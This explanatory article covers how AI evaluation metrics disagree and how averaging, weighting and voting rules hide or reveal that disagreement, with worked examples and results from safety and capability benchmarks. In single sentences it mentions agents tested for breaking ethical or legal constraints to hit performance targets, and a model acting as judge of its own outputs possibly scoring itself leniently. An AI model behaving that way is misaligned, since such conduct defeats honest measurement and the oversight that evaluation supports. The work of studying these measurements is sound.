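# Reporting disagreement among AI evaluation metrics instead of averaging it away

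## What it means for evaluation metrics to disagree

People who build, buy or regulate AI models judge them largely by testing them. A tester gives a model a set of questions or tasks, scores the responses, and compares the score with those of other models. Some tests measure capability, such as writing software or recalling facts, and others measure safety, such as whether a model helps a user who is planning a fraud. The same models often rank differently on different tests, so the best model on one can be mediocre or worse on another. The usual response is to average the scores into a single number, which produces a clean ranking but hides the disagreement. The alternative is to report which tests favour which model, by how much, and how certain the gap is.

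### Metrics, benchmarks, scorers and constructs

A *metric* is a rule that turns a model's behaviour on a set of test items (individual questions or tasks) into a number. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items together with its metric. Usage varies. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks. According to a footnote, other people call this a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing.

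The *scorer* is the part of a benchmark that judges a response. A fixed rule can score a multiple-choice test, but free-form answers need a person or, often, a second language model that works from written instructions and a threshold for what counts as a failure. Small choices in how responses are scored can greatly change a model's rank. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 26 small language models and uses scorers that could call a response safe, unsafe or ambiguous. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, two judge models directly contradicted each other on only 4% of responses. But ambiguous verdicts had to be converted to a number, and the choice of number moved a model's position in the ranking by an average of 7.4 places with one judge and 4.5 with the other.

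A *construct* is the property a tester wants a metric to measure, such as mathematical reasoning or resistance to manipulation. Testers cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the model's responses. For example, they might infer how harmful a model is from whether it gave working instructions for a crime.

### Three models and three metrics

Three invented models are scored on three metrics. Task success is the share of ordinary tasks a model completes. Refusal is the share of harmful requests it declines. Prompt injection resistance is the share of prompt injection attacks that fail. These attacks hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

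| Model | Task success | Refusal of harmful requests | Resistance to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1st) | 60 (3rd) | 70 (2nd) |
| B | 80 (2nd) | 95 (1st) | 40 (3rd) |
| C | 70 (3rd) | 90 (2nd) | 85 (1st) |

Every model comes first once, second once and third once. Even a single column can be hard to interpret. B's 95 on refusal could mean that B recognises harmful requests, or that it refuses many requests of every kind. A model that refused everything would score 100. The testing firm Artificial Analysis met this problem when it built a safety score for people choosing models, so its *Toward a safer future* (2026) reports both the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones.

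### Putting a number on agreement

*Rank disagreement* exists when two metrics place at least one pair of models in opposite orders. Kendall's tau measures how much of it there is. It needs only the winner of each pair:

| Pair | Task success | Refusal | Injection resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A |
| A and C | A | C | C |
| B and C | B | B | C |

Tau for two metrics is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give +1 and reversed rankings give −1. Task success and refusal agree only about B and C, task success and injection resistance agree only about A and B, and refusal and injection resistance agree only about A and C, so tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 in all three cases.

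An average tau of −1/3 is the most that three metrics can disagree, though it may look mild on a scale that runs down to −1. Each pair of models has only two possible winners, so at least two of the three metrics must agree on every pair.

Spearman's correlation (ρ) does a similar job with the size of the moves instead of the pairs. For each model, take the difference d between its positions on the two metrics. With n models and no ties,

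ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Squaring d gives more weight to one model moving from one end of the ranking to the other than to several models moving a few places. ρ also ranges from −1 to +1. Studies of AI benchmarks use both statistics, but a ρ of 0.6 and a tau of 0.6 do not describe the same amount of agreement.

Kendall's W handles several rankings at once. Add up each model's positions across the m metrics, and let S be the sum of squared differences between those totals and their mean. Then, without ties,

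W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

In the example, A's positions are 1, 3 and 2, B's are 2, 1 and 3, and C's are 3, 2 and 1. Each set adds to 6. Because the totals are equal, S = 0 and W = 0, which means the three metrics show no overall agreement about which model is best. If all three metrics had produced the same order, the totals would have been 3, 6 and 9, S would have been 18, and W would have been 12 × 18 / (9 × 24) = 1.

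W cannot go below zero, and random rankings give an average W of 1/m for m metrics, which is one third for three metrics and one quarter for four. A small positive W can therefore mean less agreement than chance would produce on average. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports W = 0.10 for eleven models on four benchmarks, below the chance average of 0.25.

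All of these statistics are also unreliable when there are few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a benchmark on which models judge records of an agent's actions with one on which models act as agents and receive harmful tasks. An agent here is a model that can use tools and take actions. Across seven models, Spearman's correlation was −0.64, so models that were better at recognizing harmless records seemed to do more harm when acting. Across eighteen models, it was +0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from the eighteen had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. With only three models and no ties, tau can take just four values, so the −1/3 above describes A, B and C but doesn't show that refusal and task success conflict in general.

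### Different levels, different orders, and noise

Suppose a second tester uses a stricter scorer for refusal, and the three models get 40, 75 and 70 in place of 60, 95 and 90. Every score drops by 20 points, but the order stays the same. Tau between the two sets of scores is therefore +1, because rank statistics depend only on order. A buyer who wants the model with the most refusals would choose B either way, but a laboratory that requires a score of at least 50 would pass A with the first scorer and fail it with the stricter one.

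Metrics can differ widely on the same responses. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected 13 open models' responses to the prompts from five safety benchmarks, then judged them with every benchmark's scorer. They generated each response once and reused it, so only the judging differed. For the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer marked 12% of the same responses unsafe. The first scorer counts almost any answer as a failure, while the second looks for specific harmful detail.

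The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, but only in parts of the ranking. After dropping the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely separated the models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found Google's Gemma 2 among the three safest models under every remaining combination. Two models modified to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. A finance-tuned model in the middle of the table ranged over nine positions. Differences in scores and differences in ranking usually occur together, and finding out which models each one affects takes a separate check.

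A *reversal* is the more serious case for anyone choosing between models. For example, A leads B by 10 points on task success but trails by 35 on refusal. Li and colleagues report a real reversal between xAI's Grok 4.20 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, Grok had an unsafe score of 0.74 and GPT-5.4 had 0.04. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Grok and 100% of the time against GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart on both benchmarks. GPT-5.4 was also the judge on AgentHarm and may have been lenient with itself, but it would have had to be extraordinarily lenient to account for a gap of 0.70.

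In the same data, GPT-5.4 looks safer than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm (0.04 against 0.06), while Claude looks safer on ODCV-Bench (0.12 against 0.24), which tests whether agents break ethical or legal constraints to hit a performance target. This is a *reversal within sampling error*. AgentHarm had 50 items in this study, so the gap between the two models there amounts to a single task, and their intervals (0.01 to 0.13 and 0.02 to 0.16) overlap almost entirely. A different draw of 50 tasks could easily have put Claude ahead on both benchmarks.

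The invented table could have the same problem. B beats C on refusal by 95 to 90, and C beats B on injection resistance by 85 to 40. If each metric rests on 100 independent items, the 95% margin on the refusal gap is about 7 points, so B's 5-point lead could be chance. With 1,000 items, the margin shrinks to a little over 2 points, and the lead is unlikely to be chance. The example assumes tests large enough for every gap in the table to be real.

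How large a difference between two models must be to count as significant depends on which kind of accuracy is being compared. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more relevant to most people who read a leaderboard, because they care about how models perform on new questions.

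### One construct or several

The columns of the example measure different constructs, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. A model can be good at its work and also easy to hijack. Wang and colleagues make this point about the agent benchmarks they tested, which they did not expect to agree. Each benchmark remains valid for its own purpose when they disagree, but a developer choosing a model cannot use one score in place of another.

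Metrics can measure different constructs even when they use the same test items. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models on one set of factual questions with three metrics. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, so a model can lower it by declining to answer instead of answering wrongly. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and neither rewards nor penalises refusals. At the start of November 2026, a different model led on each metric. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score (54).

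Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of wrong and declined answers) is 30/40, or 75%, and its net score (right minus wrong) is 30. A second model gets 50 right and 5 wrong and declines 45, so its accuracy is 50%, its hallucination rate is 10% and its net score is 45. The first model answers more questions correctly, but the second is better at declining those it would get wrong.

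When two metrics measure the same construct, a reader has some reason to expect them to agree. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, but Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. A reader who saw only one of these results would think the models either helpless or immune, depending on the benchmark. InjecAgent could also hardly rank the models, since ten of the twelve tied at 0%.

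Metrics for one construct can part ways even over an identical set of answers. R-Judge, the benchmark of agent records that Wang and colleagues used, asks whether a model can tell unsafe records from harmless ones. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

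About 52.7% of the records in R-Judge are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models tested, even though those five can distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones to some degree. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on unsafe and harmless records, is only 0.5, which is what random guessing would score on average. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes such conflicts as the normal result of using metrics that penalise errors differently.

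It is not always easy to tell whether metrics measure one construct or several. The five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI companies, and all produce a number for "unsafe" responses. But one scorer flags anything ethically concerning, another flags policy violations, and another flags usable detail. Whether these are competing measurements of harmfulness or measurements of separate things depends partly on how we choose to define "harmful". Finding the cause of a given disagreement takes further tests.

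### Who has to deal with it

Different readers of evaluation results need different things from the table of A, B and C. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among these readers, alongside the technical staff who run the tests. AI companies also cite benchmark results in the documents they publish with new models, and regulators use them to assess risk.

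A buyer has to pick one model, and which columns matter depends on the job. B's 40% on injection resistance is alarming for an assistant that reads email from strangers, but it may hardly matter for a tool that sees only the company's own files.

A laboratory deciding on a release is usually considering only one model, so the level of that model's score matters much more than its rank among rivals. If the model is B, the laboratory needs to know whether stopping 40% of injection attacks is tolerable, and whether another benchmark for the same construct would have given 40% or 90%.

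A regulator has to judge whether a company's report supports the company's claims. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That helps, but the regulator also needs to know which metrics the company ran and left out. B's developer could use a sound method and truthfully report that B refuses 95% of harmful requests, but a regulator who saw only that figure would not know about the 40.

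## What an average assumes, and when it is justified

Averaged across their three metrics, the invented models score 73.3 (A), 71.7 (B) and 81.7 (C), so C wins clearly despite coming last on task success. A *composite score* like this saves the reader from weighing three columns, and it can be more accurate than any one of them. The argument for trusting it has four premises:

- The scores share a scale, so a point on one metric is worth about as much as a point on another.
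- The weights suit whoever will use the result.
- A gain on one metric can make up for a loss on another.
- The metrics are noisy readings of one underlying quality.

If the metrics all measure the same quality, the choice of scale, the weights and the offsetting of low scores by high ones matter much less. Almost any positive weights will give a similar ranking, and the offsetting is mostly measurement errors cancelling out. If the metrics measure different qualities, an average is a judgement about how much each quality is worth, and whoever reports it has to justify the scale, the weights and the offsetting.

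### A common scale

Expressing all three columns of the example as percentages doesn't make them comparable. Ten more points of task success means ten more finished jobs in every hundred, while ten more points of injection resistance means ten fewer hijackings in every hundred attacks. The number of finished jobs that would make up for one hijacking depends on how often anyone attacks and what the attacker could reach.

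Capability benchmarks have the same problem in a less obvious form. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares two benchmarks of equal estimated difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The same improvement in a model would raise its expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. For models in that range, ARC-AGI would account for most of the change in a plain average of the two. Doubling a score also needn't mean doubling the ability, because a model that scores zero on a benchmark seldom lacks the ability altogether, as Gregory Lewis points out in *General capability* (2026).

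Testers often respond by rescaling each column so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the example, this gives A an average of 0.56, B 0.50 and C 0.62. C still wins, but by much less, because rescaling changes the weights, perhaps without the tester noticing. Dividing each column by its range (20 points for task success, 35 for refusal, 45 for injection resistance) ranks the models the same way as weighting the original scores 50%, 28% and 22% respectively.

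Those hidden weights also depend on which models are in the table. If a weak fourth model is added, with scores of 70, 10 and 0, the ranges for refusal and injection resistance both grow to 85 points. The range for task success stays at 20, so task success carries 68% of the weight. The rescaled averages become 0.80 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.65 for C. C drops from first place to third, although the original scores of A, B and C have not changed.

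A fixed scale avoids this, but somebody has to choose it. Artificial Analysis's index includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Its results are reported as an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. To fit the rating into the index, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a weight of 15%. A lead of 90 Elo points is therefore worth about 0.7 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth about 1.4 points without changing the published weight.

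### The weights

If task success has weight *w* and the other two metrics split the rest equally, A scores 65 + 25*w* and C scores 87.5 − 17.5*w*. A overtakes C when *w* exceeds 22.5/42.5, or about 53%. B wins with weights of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, which give it 87.0 against 82.8 for C and 71.0 for A. A buyer could reasonably choose any of these weightings. A company whose model never reads outside material might give injection resistance a weight of 5%, but a company building an email assistant would not.

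Equal weights are also a choice, and how much each skill counts depends on which tests happen to be on the list. If the tester adds a second refusal benchmark that gives the same scores as the first, refusal gets half the total weight and B overtakes A, 77.5 to 70.0.

One way to justify a set of weights is to derive them from people's preferences. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) starts from a target ranking of models by helpfulness and honesty, and learns benchmark weights to reproduce it. Plain aggregation of the scores gave a ranking that correlated positively with the target, but all five learning methods did much better, ordering more than 70% of model pairs correctly. Learned weights are only as good as the preferences behind them, and a buyer with other priorities would need to learn different weights.

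Published indices change their weights fairly often. Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in the January 2026 version of its index, and The Decoder reported that the top score was 50, down from 73 in the previous version. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and shifted the weights towards agentic work. The current version gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. Within knowledge work, AA-Briefcase counts three times as much as GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents. These decisions may all be sensible, but a score of 50 from January doesn't mean the same thing as a score of 50 from November.

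### Making up for a loss

An average is a *compensatory rule*, which means a high score on one metric can offset a low score on another. A fourth model with scores of 100, 100 and 50 would average 83.3 and rank above C, even though half of the injection attacks against it succeed.

An average lets a good score on one metric offset a bad score on another, and sometimes that is right. If two metrics cover two kinds of paperwork, time saved on one makes up for time lost on the other. Offsetting is harder to accept when one failure can do damage that good work can't repair. A buyer in that position may prefer a minimum score that each model has to reach.

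Several tests in the Artificial Analysis index don't let a model make up for failing one requirement by meeting others. AutomationBench-AA, which covers office software workflows, gives a task zero if the model breaks any guardrail, however many objectives it met. GDP.pdf credits an attempt only if it meets every criterion. But the index then averages these scores with the rest, so a model that often breaks guardrails can recover the lost points in physics or coding.

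A geometric mean limits compensation between scores but still allows it. It multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, so equal percentage gains count equally, whereas in an arithmetic mean equal point gains do. For B, raising injection resistance from 40 to 44 is worth as much as raising task success from 80 to 88.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of success rates | Geometric mean of failure rates (lower is better) |
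|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.3 | 72.3 | 22.9 |
| B | 71.7 | 67.2 | 18.2 |
| C | 81.7 | 81.2 | 16.5 |

Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers B's overall score the most, because B scored 40 on injection resistance. The last column uses the same data but counts the 60% of injection attacks that succeed against B instead of the 40% that fail, and B now beats A. A geometric mean can reverse the ranking of two models depending on whether the tester counts successes or failures, which an arithmetic mean never does. The geometric mean is also zero if any one score is zero, so a model with scores of 100, 100 and 0 does no better than one that scores 0 on everything.

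The best-known case of switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean is the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income for each country. The programme made the change in 2010 so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula put very little value on longer lives in the poorest countries. A geometric mean gives most weight to the lowest score, which in those countries is often income, so a poor country could let life expectancy fall and still improve its index with a little economic growth.

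### Noisy readings of one quality

The statistical case for averaging is strongest when every metric measures the same thing with some error. Suppose each of *m* metrics gives a model's true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors on any two metrics have correlation ρ. The average then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If nine metrics have uncorrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 6 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of only 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 4.5 points, and adding more metrics barely reduces it. Errors can easily be correlated, for instance if the same judge model scores several of the benchmarks or a developer's training data resembles several of them.

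This premise is also the easiest to check, because metrics that track one quality should mostly agree about which models are better. In the example, task success, refusal and injection resistance fail this check. Every pair has a tau of −1/3, and the gaps are too large to be noise.

Real capability benchmarks agree with each other much more. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for those in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. It also warned that these figures depend heavily on which models are in the data. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and nearly any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Benchmarks will probably agree less when a buyer is choosing between models released in the same month.

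Scores on some benchmarks can also predict scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid some of the scores in a table of results and predicted them from the rest. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. That is accurate enough to save a lot of testing, but the figure excludes pairs of models with closer scores.

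Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum that explains the most of what remains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as expected if it reflects a general capability. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

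The post offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Past scores look nearly the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for a new model, because in the contingent world its developer could neglect one area and the average would no longer describe the model well. The post treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and later results are consistent with that. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found the pattern in most generations of Claude, though the two most recent models it names, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were within one point of their general level in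 mathematics.

### The same preparation for every model

The strongest evidence for reporting a single number comes from an experiment that removed a likely cause of disagreement between benchmarks. A model can do well on a benchmark because its training data happened to resemble the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) therefore gave every model the same preparation for each benchmark. They took 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, trained a copy of each model on each benchmark's training data, and tested the 1,464 copies on questions left out of that training.

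Without the extra training, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With it, the average tau was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark that had disagreed with nearly all the others, went from an average tau of 0.23 to 0.74. The two mathematics benchmarks, which one might have expected to agree from the start, went from 0.55 to 0.84. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

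Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the agreement didn't arise because the training made the models more alike, at least for base models, which haven't yet been tuned to act as assistants. They measured how well each model, before the training, predicted recent text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and a repository of research papers. For base models, that ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training (tau of 0.78), so the order existed beforehand. For models already tuned to follow instructions, which are the ones most people use, tau was only 0.51.

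The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed to the agreement. Nearly all of them were multiple-choice tests of capability. Zhang and colleagues dropped six others because of anomalies in training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Benchmarks on which training works unevenly are the most likely to keep disagreeing afterwards.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reached a similar result with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. Their method needs one question with a known answer, to teach the format. The model is then trained on the benchmark's own questions, with a reward for each answer that matches the most common one among its attempts at that question. Rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more consistent.

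Wang and Heckel also compared a Qwen mathematics model with versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning. The tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but that lead almost vanished once every model had the same practice. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage, so familiarity doesn't explain everything. Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the older approach. One model's accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset they used for the preparatory training, so testers who give every model the same preparation still have to choose what that preparation is.

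Both experiments measure what a model can do after adaptation. According to Zhang's *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, ordinary leaderboards show users what works best immediately, while rankings after training show what tends to adapt best. A company that plans to fine-tune an open model should care about rankings after training, but someone who will use a model as released should not. The difference is decisive for safety metrics. A tester could train A on examples of refusal until it declined 95% of harmful requests and looked as safe as B, but the buyer would still receive the released version of A, which declines 60%.

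### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, takes the idea of a single capability and builds a statistical model around it. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

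1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point, and accounts for the difference between WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% are little help in comparing models. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

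This handles the scale far better than a plain average does, and nobody sets the weights by hand. But the ECI assumes that each model has a single capability. If a model is strong at software and weak at mathematics, the formula can only treat the difference as noise. A benchmark whose results differ from the others tends to get a shallow slope or a large noise term, and so has less influence on the result. That is appropriate if the benchmark is a bad measure of general capability, but it discards useful information if the benchmark is a good measure of something else. The published 90% intervals also assume a single scale. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics and software.

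### What a current index can hide

On September 9, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its index, at 53 points each. Despite the tie, the models differed substantially. Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command line, and cost $3.26 per task against Fable's $7.63. Astra also scored 6 points more than its predecessor on the index but did worse on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. Its hallucination rate, which measures how often it gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one, had fallen from 92% to 51%.

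Other leading models guess much more or much less often. On Artificial Analysis' current factual test, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy (68%) and net score (46) imply that it got about 22 questions in 100 wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score (54) and hallucination rate (11%) imply about 59 right answers in 100, 5 wrong ones and 36 questions that it mostly declined to answer. Fable gave more right answers than Gemini, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

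The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, so one extra point of accuracy counts as much as two points off the hallucination rate. Fable gains about 0.9 index points on Carbon from accuracy and loses about 2.9 from hallucination. The net loss is 2 points, which a model could make up by scoring 14 points higher on the index's test of scientific computing. A law firm looking for a research assistant would probably not accept more wrong answers in exchange for better scientific computing, and couldn't tell from the total that one had offset the other.

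For some metrics, people don't even agree on whether a higher score is better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a 100% score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, among the model's achievements. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes an index of cybersecurity skill on which a higher score likewise means a more capable model. A safety team deciding whether to release GPT-6 Astra would see its ExploitBench score as a reason for stronger safeguards.

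Averaging capability with safety can hide differences between models in both. Suppose an older model scores 60 on general capability and 30 on hacking, and a newer one scores 90 and 60. A tester who treats hacking skill as a risk might subtract the hacking score from 100, which gives safety scores of 70 and 40. Both models then average 65, although the newer one is much more useful and much more dangerous if misused.

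## Voting rules and Arrow's theorem applied to benchmarks

Averaging requires an exchange rate between metrics, such as how many finished jobs make up for one hijacking. A tester who doesn't want to choose a rate can keep only each metric's ranking of the models. The metrics are then like voters and the models like candidates, and combining the rankings becomes a problem in *social choice theory*, the study of how to turn many rankings into one. *Metritocracy* (2025) cites a surge of papers that treat benchmarks this way.

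### Majority cycles

The simplest voting rule is *pairwise majority*, under which one model beats another if it scores better on more metrics. In the invented example, A beats B by two metrics to one (task success and injection resistance), and B beats C by two to one (task success and refusal). But C beats A by two to one (refusal and injection resistance). Whichever model the tester puts first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

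The Marquis de Condorcet described this *majority cycle* in 1785. Each metric ranks the options from best to worst, and the cycle appears only when someone counts the votes pair by pair. The cycle also makes the choice depend on the order of the comparisons. A buyer who compares A with B and then the winner with C ends up with C. A buyer who starts with B and C ends up with A, and one who starts with A and C ends up with B.

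Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same pattern in real data. They used results from HELM, a suite that records several metrics for each language model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. In Formal Logic, three models ranked as follows:

| Position | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
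| 2nd | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These models are years old, but newer ones could produce the same cycle.

One byte is a single character, so GPT-3.5's answers were shorter than GPT-4's by less than a fifth of a character on average. Using only the rankings gives that difference as much weight as GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy. Without the scores, the tester doesn't have to decide how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth, but also can't see that the difference in length is trivial.

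### Ways of counting the votes

Other rules can produce a ranking where pairwise majority produces a cycle. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three models, here called P, Q and R, and nine tasks as the voters:

| Tasks | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | P, Q, R |
| 5 to 7 | Q, R, P |
| 8 and 9 | R, P, Q |

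P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, which is another cycle. No model is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning one that beats every other model by pairwise majority.

The *Borda count* gives a model one point for every rival it beats on every task. With three models, that means two points for first place, one for second and none for last. The *mean win rate*, which HELM uses, divides the same wins by a total that is equal for every model. With *m* models and *n* tasks, Zhang and Hardt write it as

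win rate = (wins over all rivals and tasks) / (*m* × *n*).

The two rules therefore always produce the same ranking. P and Q have 10 wins each and R has 7, so P and Q tie at 10/27.

A *Kemeny ranking* is the order of models that has the fewest pairwise disagreements, in total, with the individual rankings. The order P, Q, R disagrees with three tasks about P and Q, two about Q and R, and five about P and R, for a total of 10. Every other order has at least 12 disagreements. Gordienko and colleagues point out that when the pairwise majorities form a strict ranking without cycles, that ranking is also the Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the Kemeny ranking can be hard to find, because twenty models have more than two quintillion possible orders and no known method is fast in every case. Some researchers use the Borda count as an approximation.

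Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, left the Kemeny ranking out of their toolkit for this reason and offered eight other rules. Here is how all nine would handle P, Q and R:

| Rule | How it compares models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | P wins with 4 |
| Borda count | One point per rival beaten | P and Q tie |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | P wins, 6.0 to Q's 5.7 |
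| Threshold | Fewest last places | Q wins with 2 |
| Baldwin | Drop the lowest Borda score, recount, repeat | P wins |
| Condorcet | Beats every rival by majority | No winner |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten minus rivals lost to | All three tie |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat | P wins, losing at most 5 tasks to 4 |
| Kemeny | Order with the fewest contradictions | P, Q, R |

The right rule depends on what the tester wants. Plurality suits someone looking for a specialist, because it ignores everything below first place. The threshold rule suits someone who wants to avoid a model that does worst on any task, which is why Q wins under it.

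Rofin and colleagues also applied five of the rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding whose leaderboards ranked systems by average score. On GLUE, every rule produced the same winner as the average, but the full rankings differed a lot. Kendall's tau with the average was 0.41 for the Borda count, 0.23 for Copeland and close to zero for plurality and minimax. Ties explain some of this. Most systems never came first on a task, so plurality left 25 of the 30 tied with another. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places, reaching second under plurality and Dowdall because people had the best score on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, three of the five rules produced a different winner from the average.

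### How a losing model can change the winner

Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth model, S. It ranks directly below Q on tasks 1 to 7 and last on tasks 8 and 9, so Q beats it on all nine. Adding S doesn't change the order of P, Q and R on any task.

| Model | Wins before | Wins over S | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Q | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| R | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| S | – | – | 10 |

The tie is gone and Q leads. Zhang and Hardt print P's new win rate as 17/36, but their rankings give 16/36; Q leads with either figure. Four models form six pairs, so nine tasks produce 54 wins, which is the sum of 16, 19, 9 and 10.

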